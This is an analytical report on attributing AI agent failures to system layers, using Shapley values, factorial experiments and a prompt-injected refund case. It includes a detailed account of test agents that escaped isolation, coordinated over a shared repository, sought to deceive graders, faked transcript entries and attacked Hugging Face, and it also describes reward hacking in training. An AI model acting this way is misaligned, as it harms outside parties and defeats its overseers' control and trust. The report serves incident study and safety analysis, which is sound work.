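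These scores come from a single random seed. Averaged over ten seeds, tool use with both additions scored 0.220, whereas it would have scored 0.175 if the losses had simply added up. The difference was 0.126 with the single seed and only 0.045 with ten, so most of the apparent interaction was probably chance.

Liu also found that a statistical model without any interactions explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Much of that variation arose because the tool-use instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without them scored close to zero whatever else they had. The 91.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about how the other components work together, and doesn't show that testing components separately is good enough.

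The paper also says that adding components one at a time misses the best combination for maths problems, because every addition to tool use lowers accuracy, but its results contradict this. Tool use alone solved 22% of the problems, tool use with reflection solved 33%, and adding structured reasoning to those two gave the best result, 43%. Adding the most helpful component at each step could have found that combination.

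### Objections to Shapley values

*AgentSHAP* (2025) measures the importance of an agent's tools with Shapley values, which it calls "the unique fair attribution method". The claim rests on four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. The shares must add up to the total, parts with the same effect in every combination must get equal shares, and a part that never has an effect must get nothing. The fourth axiom, additivity, says that a part's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its shares in each.

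The strongest critics have studied the features of predictive models rather than the layers of deployed systems. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that satisfying the axioms doesn't make the result a good explanation. They object especially to additivity, because the sum of two games has no clear meaning for a predictive model. This objection is weaker for failure rates. If the shop counts unauthorised refunds and leaked addresses separately, it can sensibly add the two counts, and also add a layer's shares of them. The other objections apply to layers more directly.

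The shares depend on which reference versions the investigator chooses. Suppose the shop had once required approval only for refunds above $500, and the investigator uses that rule as the reference for the scaffolding. Restoring the rule would not stop a $400 refund, so the missing approval step's share falls from 0.237 to zero, while the prompt line's share rises to 0.27 and the document's to 0.53. Both calculations cover the same incident and satisfy every axiom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) explains that the axioms apply to the function that assigns a value to each combination, and that different ways of constructing this function give different shares for the same system.

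In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) respond to this kind of problem by asking researchers to report their reference and how they define an absent feature. They argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, which is a good reason not to single out the Shapley value. But researchers who state their reference clearly may still have chosen a bad one.

Kumar and colleagues show that adding a redundant feature to a model can change the other features' shares, even if every prediction stays the same. Dividing the refund case into different layers has a similar effect. The shop controls both the prompt and the approval step, whose shares add up to 0.433, more than the document's 0.367. If the investigator treats the prompt and approval step as a single layer, that layer gets 0.37 and the document gets 0.43. The larger share moves from the shop to the stranger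 who wrote the forum post, although the failure rates haven't changed. Investigators should therefore decide how to divide the system before they see the results.

If one of a model's features is calculated from two others, changing it alone creates an input that could not exist. The model's response to that input still affects the Shapley values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the values mislead partly because their calculation includes sets of features that should be excluded.

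This problem affects layers less, since a company could have run last week's prompt with the current scaffolding. But some combinations make little sense. In Liu's experiment, half of the combinations had no command for submitting an answer, which is partly why tool use received 70% of the total (counting negative shares as positive). *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested every combination of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into a language a computer can check. An agent loop with no tools has nothing to do, so for that combination the paper used the result of a single direct attempt. This seems reasonable, but the tools' measured effects then include some of the difference between working in a loop and answering once.

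Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye and others to average over only some of the orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The investigator could similarly use only the order in which the refund's three conditions arose, which gives the missing step zero, the document 0.30 and the prompt line 0.50. The largest share now goes to the most recent change, which is useful for deciding whether to roll it back. The shares depend heavily on what the analyst already believes about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

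If the refund had required all three conditions, each would have received a share of 0.267. A stranger's false instruction, an employee's careless line and a safeguard that nobody built would have received the same share. This equality follows from the symmetry axiom and does not show who behaved badly.

The shares don't identify the best repair either. Removing the injected document reduces the failure rate from 0.80 to 0.04, a drop of 0.76, although the document's share is only 0.367. Kumar and colleagues explain that the effect of changing one input is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. Removing the document happens to be the most effective single repair among the three layers, but the next injected page could bring the failure back, whereas an approval step would still be in place.

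Kumar and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, which was necessary, rather than by either mutation. The missing approval step corresponds to the temperature, and the two forum pages correspond to the mutations. The Shapley value partly matches this preference, giving about 0.53 to the missing step and 0.13 to each page, but it still divides responsibility among all three where people would name a single necessary condition.

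The disagreement over whether to condition on features or intervene on them matters less for layers. If two features usually occur together, a method that conditions on one can credit it with the other's effect. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) instead treats attribution as a causal problem. With layers, an investigator can intervene by rerunning the system with a different prompt, and doesn't need to infer the effect from correlations. With these reruns, a layer that doesn't change the failure rate in any combination gets a share of zero. That removes one of the worries behind *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which proves that features irrelevant to a prediction can get larger shares than relevant ones.

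A follow-up paper, *Shapley Residuals* by Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, proposes publishing residuals, which measure what the shares leave out. It compares the functions $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. When every input is 1, both functions equal 3 and every input has a Shapley value of 1, although $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact only in the second function. The residuals are all zero for the first function but nonzero for $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the second. In another example, an input that clearly matters gets a share of zero because its separate effect and its interaction cancel out.

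For an incident with three layers, publishing the eight failure rates is simpler. The shares can be calculated from the rates, but not the other way around. The shop can also use the rates to see what each repair, or each pair of repairs, would achieve.

### When changing one layer affects another

Even testing every combination of layers can be misleading if the layers were built to work together. Suppose a shop upgrades its model but keeps a prompt written for the old one, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 20%. Restoring the old model brings the rate back to 5%, and so does rewriting the prompt for the new model. Each layer therefore looks entirely responsible for the increase, even though each works well with a compatible version of the other.

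The weights and the scaffolding can fit each other in the same way. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) added tools and instructions to Claude Code instead of building a new scaffold, partly to preserve habits that models learn in the scaffold they are trained with. They didn't test this reason directly, since most of their experiments ran a DeepSeek model in Claude Code. If they are right, the change in performance when a model moves to unfamiliar scaffolding reflects the loss of fit as well as the quality of the scaffolding.

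Developers could reduce such a mismatch by adapting the remaining parts after removing one, but the ablations in *Harness^2* deliberately left the other components as they were. Leaving them unchanged is right for investigating an incident, because the investigator wants to know how the deployed system would have behaved with one change. Someone deciding whether a component is worth keeping should also test a system adapted to work without it.

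**Compensation.** An agent can also adapt during a run by finding missing information elsewhere. Ho and colleagues gave their agent incomplete instructions for setting up a simulation, along with a tool for asking a simulated supervisor about the missing details. It used the tool in only two of 64 trials. In the others, it mostly copied values from example files, and in one task 15 of the 26 missing values appeared in other examples it could read. Removing the supervisor would have made almost no difference, but the supervisor might have mattered a great deal without the examples.

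The same could happen with the refund. If the investigator deletes the forum page, the agent might find a similar rule in a saved note that it ignored in the original run. The failure rate would barely fall, and the page would seem harmless even though it caused the original refund. In compensation, unlike ordinary redundancy, the substitute becomes active only after the removal, so the original log may not show it. The investigator should read the logs of the new runs to see what the agent used instead, then remove the page and the substitute together.

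**Feedback over many turns.** Each output becomes part of the context for the next turn. The system prompt affects the agent's first reply, which affects what the customer writes next, so the user input on the fifth turn depends partly on the prompt. A rerun that changes the prompt but keeps the customer's recorded messages misses this part of the prompt's effect.

Even without such feedback, a long run can make layers appear to interact. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake on each of 40 turns, and each of two faulty layers adds two percentage points to that chance.

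| Faulty layers | Chance of a mistake on each turn | Chance of failure over 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 33% |
| One | 3% | 70% |
| Both | 5% | 87% |

On each turn, the effects of the two faults add up exactly. Over the whole run, however, each fault alone raises the failure rate by 37 points, while both together raise it by only 54. The combined increase is smaller than the sum because a run can fail only once, though it can look like partial redundancy between the faults. An investigator who finds an interaction in a long run should check whether it also exists on single turns before looking for a mechanism.

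### The cost of testing combinations

Five layers, each with an incident version and a reference version, give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. Testing each combination 200 times takes 6,400 runs, and every further layer doubles that number. With three versions of each layer, there would be 243 combinations and 48,600 runs. Replacing one layer at a time with its reference version takes only 1,200 runs, including 200 of the original incident setup, but doesn't measure interactions.

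A fractional design tests a chosen subset of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used one to study five changes to the design and training of a small language model. The study tested 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that each change was present in half of them and each on/off combination of any two changes appeared equally often. A half design like this for the five layers would need 3,200 runs, at 200 runs per combination.

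The design saves work but cannot separate some effects, a limitation statisticians call aliasing. In Sengupta's study, the effect of each change is mixed with the interaction of the other four, and the interaction of each pair is mixed with that of the other three. One measured interaction was nearly the same in both sets of training runs, but it could come from a particular pair of changes, from the other three, or from both. Repeating the runs doesn't separate these effects, because every repetition contains the same mixture.

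An investigator who uses a fractional factorial design has to assume that interactions among many layers are negligible. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) describes this assumption as the usual justification for such designs. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) adds that if only single effects and interactions between pairs exist, testing a suitable fraction of the combinations can separate all of them. But incidents often happen because several safeguards fail together, and in those cases interactions among many layers are likely to matter.

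The refund shows how large the error can be. The average effect of the prompt line is the average failure rate of all combinations that include it, minus the average of those that don't. With three layers, there are two ways to choose a balanced half of the eight combinations:

| Combinations tested | Apparent average effect of the prompt line |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.165 |
| P; R; S; and all three together | 0.36 |
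| None; P and R; P and S; R and S | −0.03 |

In one half, the estimated effect of the prompt line is more than double its actual effect, while in the other, the line appears to reduce bad refunds slightly. Both estimates are wrong because they mix the line's effect with the interaction between the document and the missing approval step.

With five layers, a half design no longer mixes the effects of single layers with those of pairs, but it would still give a misleading result in the refund case. If the weights and the customer's message had no effect, the three-way interaction among the other layers would appear as an interaction of 0.19 between the weights and the message. The investigator might then spend days looking for a kind of message that the model handles badly.

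Smaller designs have more aliasing. Ho and colleagues tested four additions to their agent with eight of the 16 possible combinations. They chose this design over single ablations because two components, such as documentation search and a check before finishing, might help only together. The design separates the effect of each component from interactions between pairs, but it mixes those interactions with one another. For example, it can't distinguish an interaction between documentation search and the check from one between the other two components, a validation tool and a memory of useful facts. The experiment did show clearly that documentation search lowered the average score, by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

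Even a reduced design can be too large to finish. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned to test 242 configurations of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but completed only 167, partly because of rate limits on model queries. These were still enough to estimate all the single effects and 28 pairwise interactions, though with less precision for one missing option.

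An investigator who plans ahead can run half of the combinations as a fractional design and the other half later to complete the full set. With the full set, the investigator can also test whether the fractional design's assumption was true. It makes sense to begin with the half that contains the incident's own combination, because the other half can't show that the failure recurs.

For most incidents, it is probably better to run each combination fewer times than to test fewer combinations. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* cites an earlier result that, if each effect is the same for every unit tested, testing a fraction of the combinations is no more precise than testing all of them with the same total number of runs. Testing a fraction does save the work of setting up more combinations. That matters when each one requires training a model, as in Sengupta's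 study, but changing a prompt or deleting a page takes almost no work. With 3,200 runs, the shop could test all 32 combinations 100 times each instead of 16 combinations 200 times each. Each combination's failure rate would be less certain, but the shop could still measure the interaction among the prompt line, the document and the missing approval step.

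## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, layer by layer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two reports name causes in every layer, but only one of their comparisons involved rerunning agents with something changed, and it changed two layers at once.

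### What happened in July

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. All of them could install software through Artifactory, a package repository OpenAI ran internally.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory and use it to exchange messages, and their activity makes it unavailable |
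| 5 to 7 July | OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, blocks the flaw the agents had used and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board inside Artifactory |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and posts them to the board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
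| 19 to 21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It stops the tests and discloses its role |

About 1,200 agents used the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers.

| Reported cause | Layer | Evidence |
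|---|---|---|
| Training that sometimes rewarded exploiting the environment | Weights | Inferred from training records |
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | User input | Inferred from which tasks came up on the board |
| A repository shared by agents that were meant to be isolated | Scaffolding | Inferred from logs |
| Messages from other agents | Closest to retrieval | Inferred from transcripts |
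| No production scaffolding or system prompt | Scaffolding and system prompt | Tested by rerunning, both together |
| No automatic review of risky actions | Scaffolding | Tested on recorded actions, without new runs |

OpenAI's response to an alert was also a cause, and it belongs to none of these layers. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alert, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Stopping it and keeping it stopped would have prevented the attack, whatever was wrong with the model or its environment.

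### Training

OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow this. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and was rewarded too. OpenAI reports that such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

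We would expect this if the rewards had taught the behaviour. But models also become more capable during training, and a more capable agent may find more holes in its environment whatever it is rewarded for. Retraining the same model without rewarding those runs would distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI reports no such experiment, and it published none for the goblins either.

A fault in the scaffolding may also have affected the weights. According to OpenAI, the research model was trained while agents could already exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory. Rebuilding Artifactory in July erased the old messages but not anything the model had learned from that period. In the transcripts, though, the agent that started the main July board discovered that it could write to Artifactory about seven hours before using it to ask for help, so it doesn't seem to have been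 repeating a memorised routine. A trained tendency to look for such channels could still have made it more likely to think of the idea.

Neither report gives the number of test runs for each model, so the 95% figure doesn't on its own show that the research model's weights made it more likely to join. If 95% of the runs had used the research model, the two models would have been equally likely to join. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the failure wasn't confined to an unreleased prototype. But Sol's agents had help, because they could read a board where most participants ran on the research model. Running Sol on the same tasks with no research model present would show how often it gets that far without that help.

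### Unsolvable tasks and a check that didn't exist

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model has ever answered correctly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. If that figure counts each task once, at most 15 of the 700 other tasks were discussed there.

An association that strong is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show that agents joined the board because their tasks were impossible. Agents also joined more often when they had larger reasoning budgets, and an agent with an unsolvable task keeps working until its budget runs out. Giving agents solvable but very long tasks with the same budgets would help separate the two effects.

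The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. Wijk and colleagues cite the ExploitGym team's estimate that about 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified weakness, which is more than the 22% that nobody has solved. Models may have solved some of the impossible tasks by another route, since OpenAI didn't check which route they took.

The missing check also matters for understanding how the attack on Hugging Face began. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They could have submitted those answers and, as far as Wijk and colleagues can tell, received full marks. But the instructions said that any other approach would fail, and the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to deceive this grader. The attack grew out of that search.

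OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or records of other runs. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap.

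If they are right, a warning against cheating helped turn ordinary cheating into an attack on another company. Removing the warning might have prevented the attack, but the agents would then have cheated and OpenAI might not have noticed. A change that would have prevented the harm can therefore still be a bad fix. Nobody has reported running the tasks without the warning.

### The repository and the messages in it

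The agents communicated through Artifactory, but the logs can't show whether they would have found another channel without it. The changes OpenAI made in early July are a partial test. It removed the credential the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable functions and started again with an empty repository. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents were exchanging messages through the repository in a new way.

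After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment entirely. But it also disabled ExploitGym, cut network access and shut down the research model, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which of these changes mattered.

The messages worked as prompt injections, although other agents working on the same test wrote them. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. On 11 July, after one agent reported a first success against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

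Most of these agents had looked for a way to cheat before they found the board, so the 90% doesn't show how the same messages would affect an agent that was working normally. Their stated reasons also combine several layers. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It may have needed both reasons to continue, or either one might have been enough.

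The two-arm experiment from the refund case would suit this question. An investigator could restore an agent to the moment before it first read the board and run it forward many times, half with the real messages and half with an empty board. Doing this for both solvable and unsolvable tasks would measure how much the effect of the messages depends on whether the task can be solved. Neither report describes such a rerun. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model, so at present even its own researchers could run the experiment only on other models.

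### "Over 100x"

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It reports that this rate "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT scaffolding and system prompt. In a later passage, OpenAI gives nearly the same result for Codex instead of ChatGPT and calls the experiments preliminary. The baseline in that passage is the kind of lightweight, generic system prompt OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The two passages may describe two experiments, or one may name the wrong product.

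OpenAI doesn't say which models it tested, how many runs it made or what either failure rate was. It also doesn't say whether the agents had the same reasoning budgets in both arms, or whether they had access to a message board. The missing model names are a serious gap. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, so the experiment may not have included the model behind most of the attack.

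The number of runs matters because demonstrating a hundredfold drop takes many of them. If the baseline failure rate were 20%, the new rate would have to be below 0.2%. Even if the production configuration never failed, bringing the upper end of the Wilson interval that low would take about 1,900 runs, and 200 runs would show only about a tenfold drop. The word "can" also leaves unclear whether the hundredfold drop was the typical result or the best of several.

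Even a real hundredfold drop would be hard to translate into the risk of another such incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. At a rate of 0.2%, 20,000 agents would still produce about 40 compromises. In July, a discovery by one agent could also spread to hundreds of others. If the evaluation ran its agents separately, it would not measure this spread.

Suppose nonetheless that the result holds, and that both arms used the same weights. It would then be the best causal evidence in either report, because it would show that the weights don't produce this behaviour at anything like the same rate in every configuration. It still wouldn't show which of the two replaced layers made the difference. With hypothetical rates of 20% for the baseline and 0.2% for the full production configuration, all of these patterns fit:

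| What reduces the failure rate | Production prompt only | Production scaffolding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 0.2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Only the scaffolding | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Either is enough | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both are necessary | 20% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Each reduces it tenfold | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |

OpenAI has reported only the last column. A company could use results for the two middle columns to tell whether it could safely write its own prompt for OpenAI's scaffolding, or use OpenAI's prompt with its own scaffolding. Part of the drop could also come from the agents having less time to look for a way out. OpenAI gave some ExploitGym agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and the production scaffolding may have imposed the usual limits.

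The comparison also doesn't rule out the weights as a cause. If both arms used the same model, it doesn't show how a different model would have behaved. A model trained without the rewards for exploiting its environment might have had a failure rate of 0.2% even with the lightweight prompt, and then replacing the weights would have worked as well as replacing the other two layers. The production prompt may only have suppressed a tendency that training produced, as OpenAI's interim prompt did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't claim that the weights played no part, and it plans changes to training. The comparison better supports OpenAI's narrower point that agents in its products are much less likely to behave this way.

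OpenAI tested another safeguard, Codex's auto-review mode, on recorded runs. In this mode, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but doesn't give a false alarm rate. As with the shop's approval step, the recordings can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks.

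The classifiers that normally block hacking requests were also off. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' outputs as unsafe, as expected, because the test consists of hacking. Turning them on would have prevented the incident mainly by preventing the test, so their being off explains little about why the agents went beyond their tasks.

### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. For the first visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI's check indicated that these covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity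 on the board.

The final set is nearly complete for agents that used the board, but it leaves out the tens of thousands that didn't. Investigators can use it to reconstruct what happened, but it is poor evidence of causes. If most of the agents on the board had unsolvable tasks or large budgets, investigators would still need to know how common these were among the agents that never joined.

Some of the transcripts are also false in places, because the agents found ways to make them show commands that had never run or outputs that commands had not produced. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because their AI classifier missed at least one known case. All the cases they detected were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the expected grader rather than people. They found no sign that agents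 had rewritten earlier entries, but they couldn't rule it out. Anyone looking for the decisive step in one of these runs would have to check the recorded actions against logs that the agent couldn't reach.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One agent overlooked much of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying but aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They say the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

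The investigation covered seven questions agreed with OpenAI. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how effective the safeguards were, or OpenAI's plans to fix the problem. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so their work does not verify the hundredfold comparison or OpenAI's account of the training records.

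Critics objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that using Sol to investigate Sol would fail badly if the models were colluding. Some also said the investigation shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact any non-public information and METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. For example, OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had to paraphrase the rest.

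METR takes a more favourable view but concedes part of this. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They took no payment apart from the credits. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report discloses. They also consider the access an excellent precedent, and OpenAI twice invited them back to work with more data. Their admission that the risk influenced the report is a reason to expect cautious wording, but it isn't evidence that any finding is wrong.

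The redactions probably matter less for attributing the failure to layers than the lack of access to the research model. Even with complete editorial freedom, Wijk and colleagues would have had only the records, because they could not query the model to see what it did when they removed the messages, changed the task or replaced the prompt.

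## From measured effects to a finding of cause

The eight failure rates from the three-layer experiment show what each repair would have achieved. The shop still has to write a finding of what caused the refund. Some readers will use it to choose a repair, and others will use it to decide who should pay back the $400.

### What the rates leave open

Suppose a software firm had built the shop's scaffolding under a contract that required staff approval for every refund above $100, but had never added the approval step.

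| Layer | Drop in the failure rate when restored | Work needed | Duty broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected forum page | 76 points | Minutes to delete this page, far longer to screen the whole index | Probably none, since its author may never have heard of the shop |
| Missing approval step | 60 points | Weeks of development, then staff time on each refund | The software firm's contract |
| Monday's line in the system prompt | 50 points | Minutes | None, since the manager who wrote it was allowed to edit the prompt |

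The forum page had the largest effect, the prompt line is the easiest to fix permanently, and the missing step is the only one that breached a duty. More reruns would only make the second column more precise.

The firm could also breach its contract without changing the failure rate, for example by deleting logs after a month when it had promised to keep them for a year. There would have been no refund without the customer's complaint, but nobody would hold her responsible.

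Courts in civil cases often ask whether a breach more likely than not made the difference on this occasion. If $p_1$ is the failure rate with the layer as it was in the incident and $p_0$ the rate with its reference version, the share of failures in which the layer made the difference lies between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{1-p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

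With $p_1 = 0.80$, that gives 95% to 100% for the page, 75% to 100% for the missing step and 62.5% to 87.5% for the prompt line. All three ranges are above one half, so each factor counts as a cause under this test, and the test can't be used to choose between them.

A duty can settle which reference version to use, though. If the question is what the firm's breach contributed, the reference has to be the scaffolding described in the contract, which required approval above $100, not the old $500 rule that reduced the missing step's share to zero.

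Responsibility also depends on what people had authorised. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) proposes asking at what level somebody authorised the agent, and whether the harm arose at that level. Users authorise a task, the software permits single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In one case, a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and do nothing until she agreed. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. A rerun with the instruction kept in memory could measure how much this scaffolding fault mattered, but it could not settle whether somebody who gives an agent the power to delete has accepted some of the risk.

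### A probable cause, a failed control or a list of factors

Accident investigators have argued for decades about how to word such conclusions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) states a probable cause and lists contributing factors. It doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

The NTSB applied this format to a case with several layers in its 2019 report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car under automated control had killed a pedestrian. It gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The software's failure to classify the victim as a pedestrian appears in the report's findings but not in its statement of probable cause.

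A board in the same style might write that the probable cause of the refund was the agent's compliance with a false instruction in a retrieved page, and that the prompt line and the missing approval step contributed. The measured effects support that ranking. Another board could rank the missing approval step first, because requiring approval would also stop the next injected page from causing a refund, and the measured rates wouldn't prove that ranking wrong.

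Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects the search for a single root cause. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she treats accidents as failures of control. People and machines at several levels are supposed to enforce a system's constraints, and the analyst asks why each of these people and machines failed to. In the refund case, the constraint is that the shop refunds no money without a returned machine or a staff member's approval. An analyst using Leveson's approach would ask why the manager could change the prompt without a test, who let a public forum's pages into the index, and how the shop came to accept scaffolding that lacked a feature in the contract. The analyst would also ask why each decision had seemed reasonable at the time.

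None of those questions concerns one of the five layers, so no rerun would have raised them. The same is true of OpenAI staff's advice in June 2026 not to stop the ExploitGym test. But nearly every organisation has some failed controls, and Leveson's method does not rank them. An organisation that can make only one repair this month also needs the failure rates to choose which.

Ezell and colleagues also draw on systems safety, but their framework gives the investigator a checklist. Its system factors include system prompts that inadvertently encourage undesirable behaviour and ineffective scaffolding. The forum page would be a contextual factor, an information environment open to malicious input. The agent's compliance would be a cognitive error, perhaps a conclusion drawn from misleading information. The framework also lists the records that could confirm each kind of factor.

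Ezell and colleagues say that cognitive errors suggest hypotheses, and a completed checklist does no more than that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study that derived 14 failure modes from 150 agent transcripts and found that verification failures were also frequent in runs that succeeded. So a factor can be present in an incident and match the checklist without having affected the outcome.

The NTSB's wording is the easiest of the three for outsiders to use, but also to misuse, because most people will remember only the first cause it names. Printing the failure rates beside it would reduce that risk. Leveson's questions are the better guide to what the shop should change after deleting the page.

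### Who can test which layer

| Party | What it can change | Records it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights and serving system | Training records, change logs, its own copy of requests and outputs |
| Deployer | System prompt, its own documents, sometimes the scaffolding | Full contexts, if it saved them, and business records |
| Tool provider | The tool and what it returns | The tool's state and errors before and after the incident |
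| User | Their own input and account settings | Messages, and the permissions they granted |

Someone who replaces only one layer is likely to blame that layer, as with models and scaffolds. The shop could therefore try a competitor's model and blame the weights, while the model's developer could try a better prompt and blame the shop. A party that tests its own layer has an interest in clearing it, and outsiders usually can't repeat the test.

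Companies also keep records for different lengths of time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store none of their inputs and outputs unless the law required it. A shop with such an agreement and no logs of its own would have no contexts to restore. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer where an agent can do more damage, for example by making purchases.

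Outsiders have even less information. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) classifies public reports in the AI Incident Database. It found that outsiders nearly always know a system's purpose and often know its methods, but seldom know the exact technical cause of a failure and have to infer likely ones. Ezell and colleagues note that, under this approach, a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities were classified as "distributional bias". Access to the training records might have shown, for example, whether the instructions to human raters were at fault.

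When knowledge of an accident is divided among several companies, the NTSB makes them parties to the investigation. They contribute engineers and records and can propose findings, but the NTSB keeps them out of its analysis and doesn't accept lawyers or insurers as their representatives. After the attack on Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a similar US body for AI, with power to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that they knew of nobody who had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

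### METR's proposals for independent investigations

In a proposal published on 28 July 2026, a month before its report on the attack, METR urged companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against its users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, 2026).

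Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the root cause. METR wants to know whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

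For this, METR asks for four kinds of access:

- running every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- running automated classifiers over the training data, to count similar incidents during training

METR also suggests retraining experiments that leave out parts of the training data. Only the first item and these experiments let an investigator change something and observe the result, and the investigators at OpenAI could do neither with the main model. The other items produce better records. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first. A $400 refund would not qualify for either investigation.

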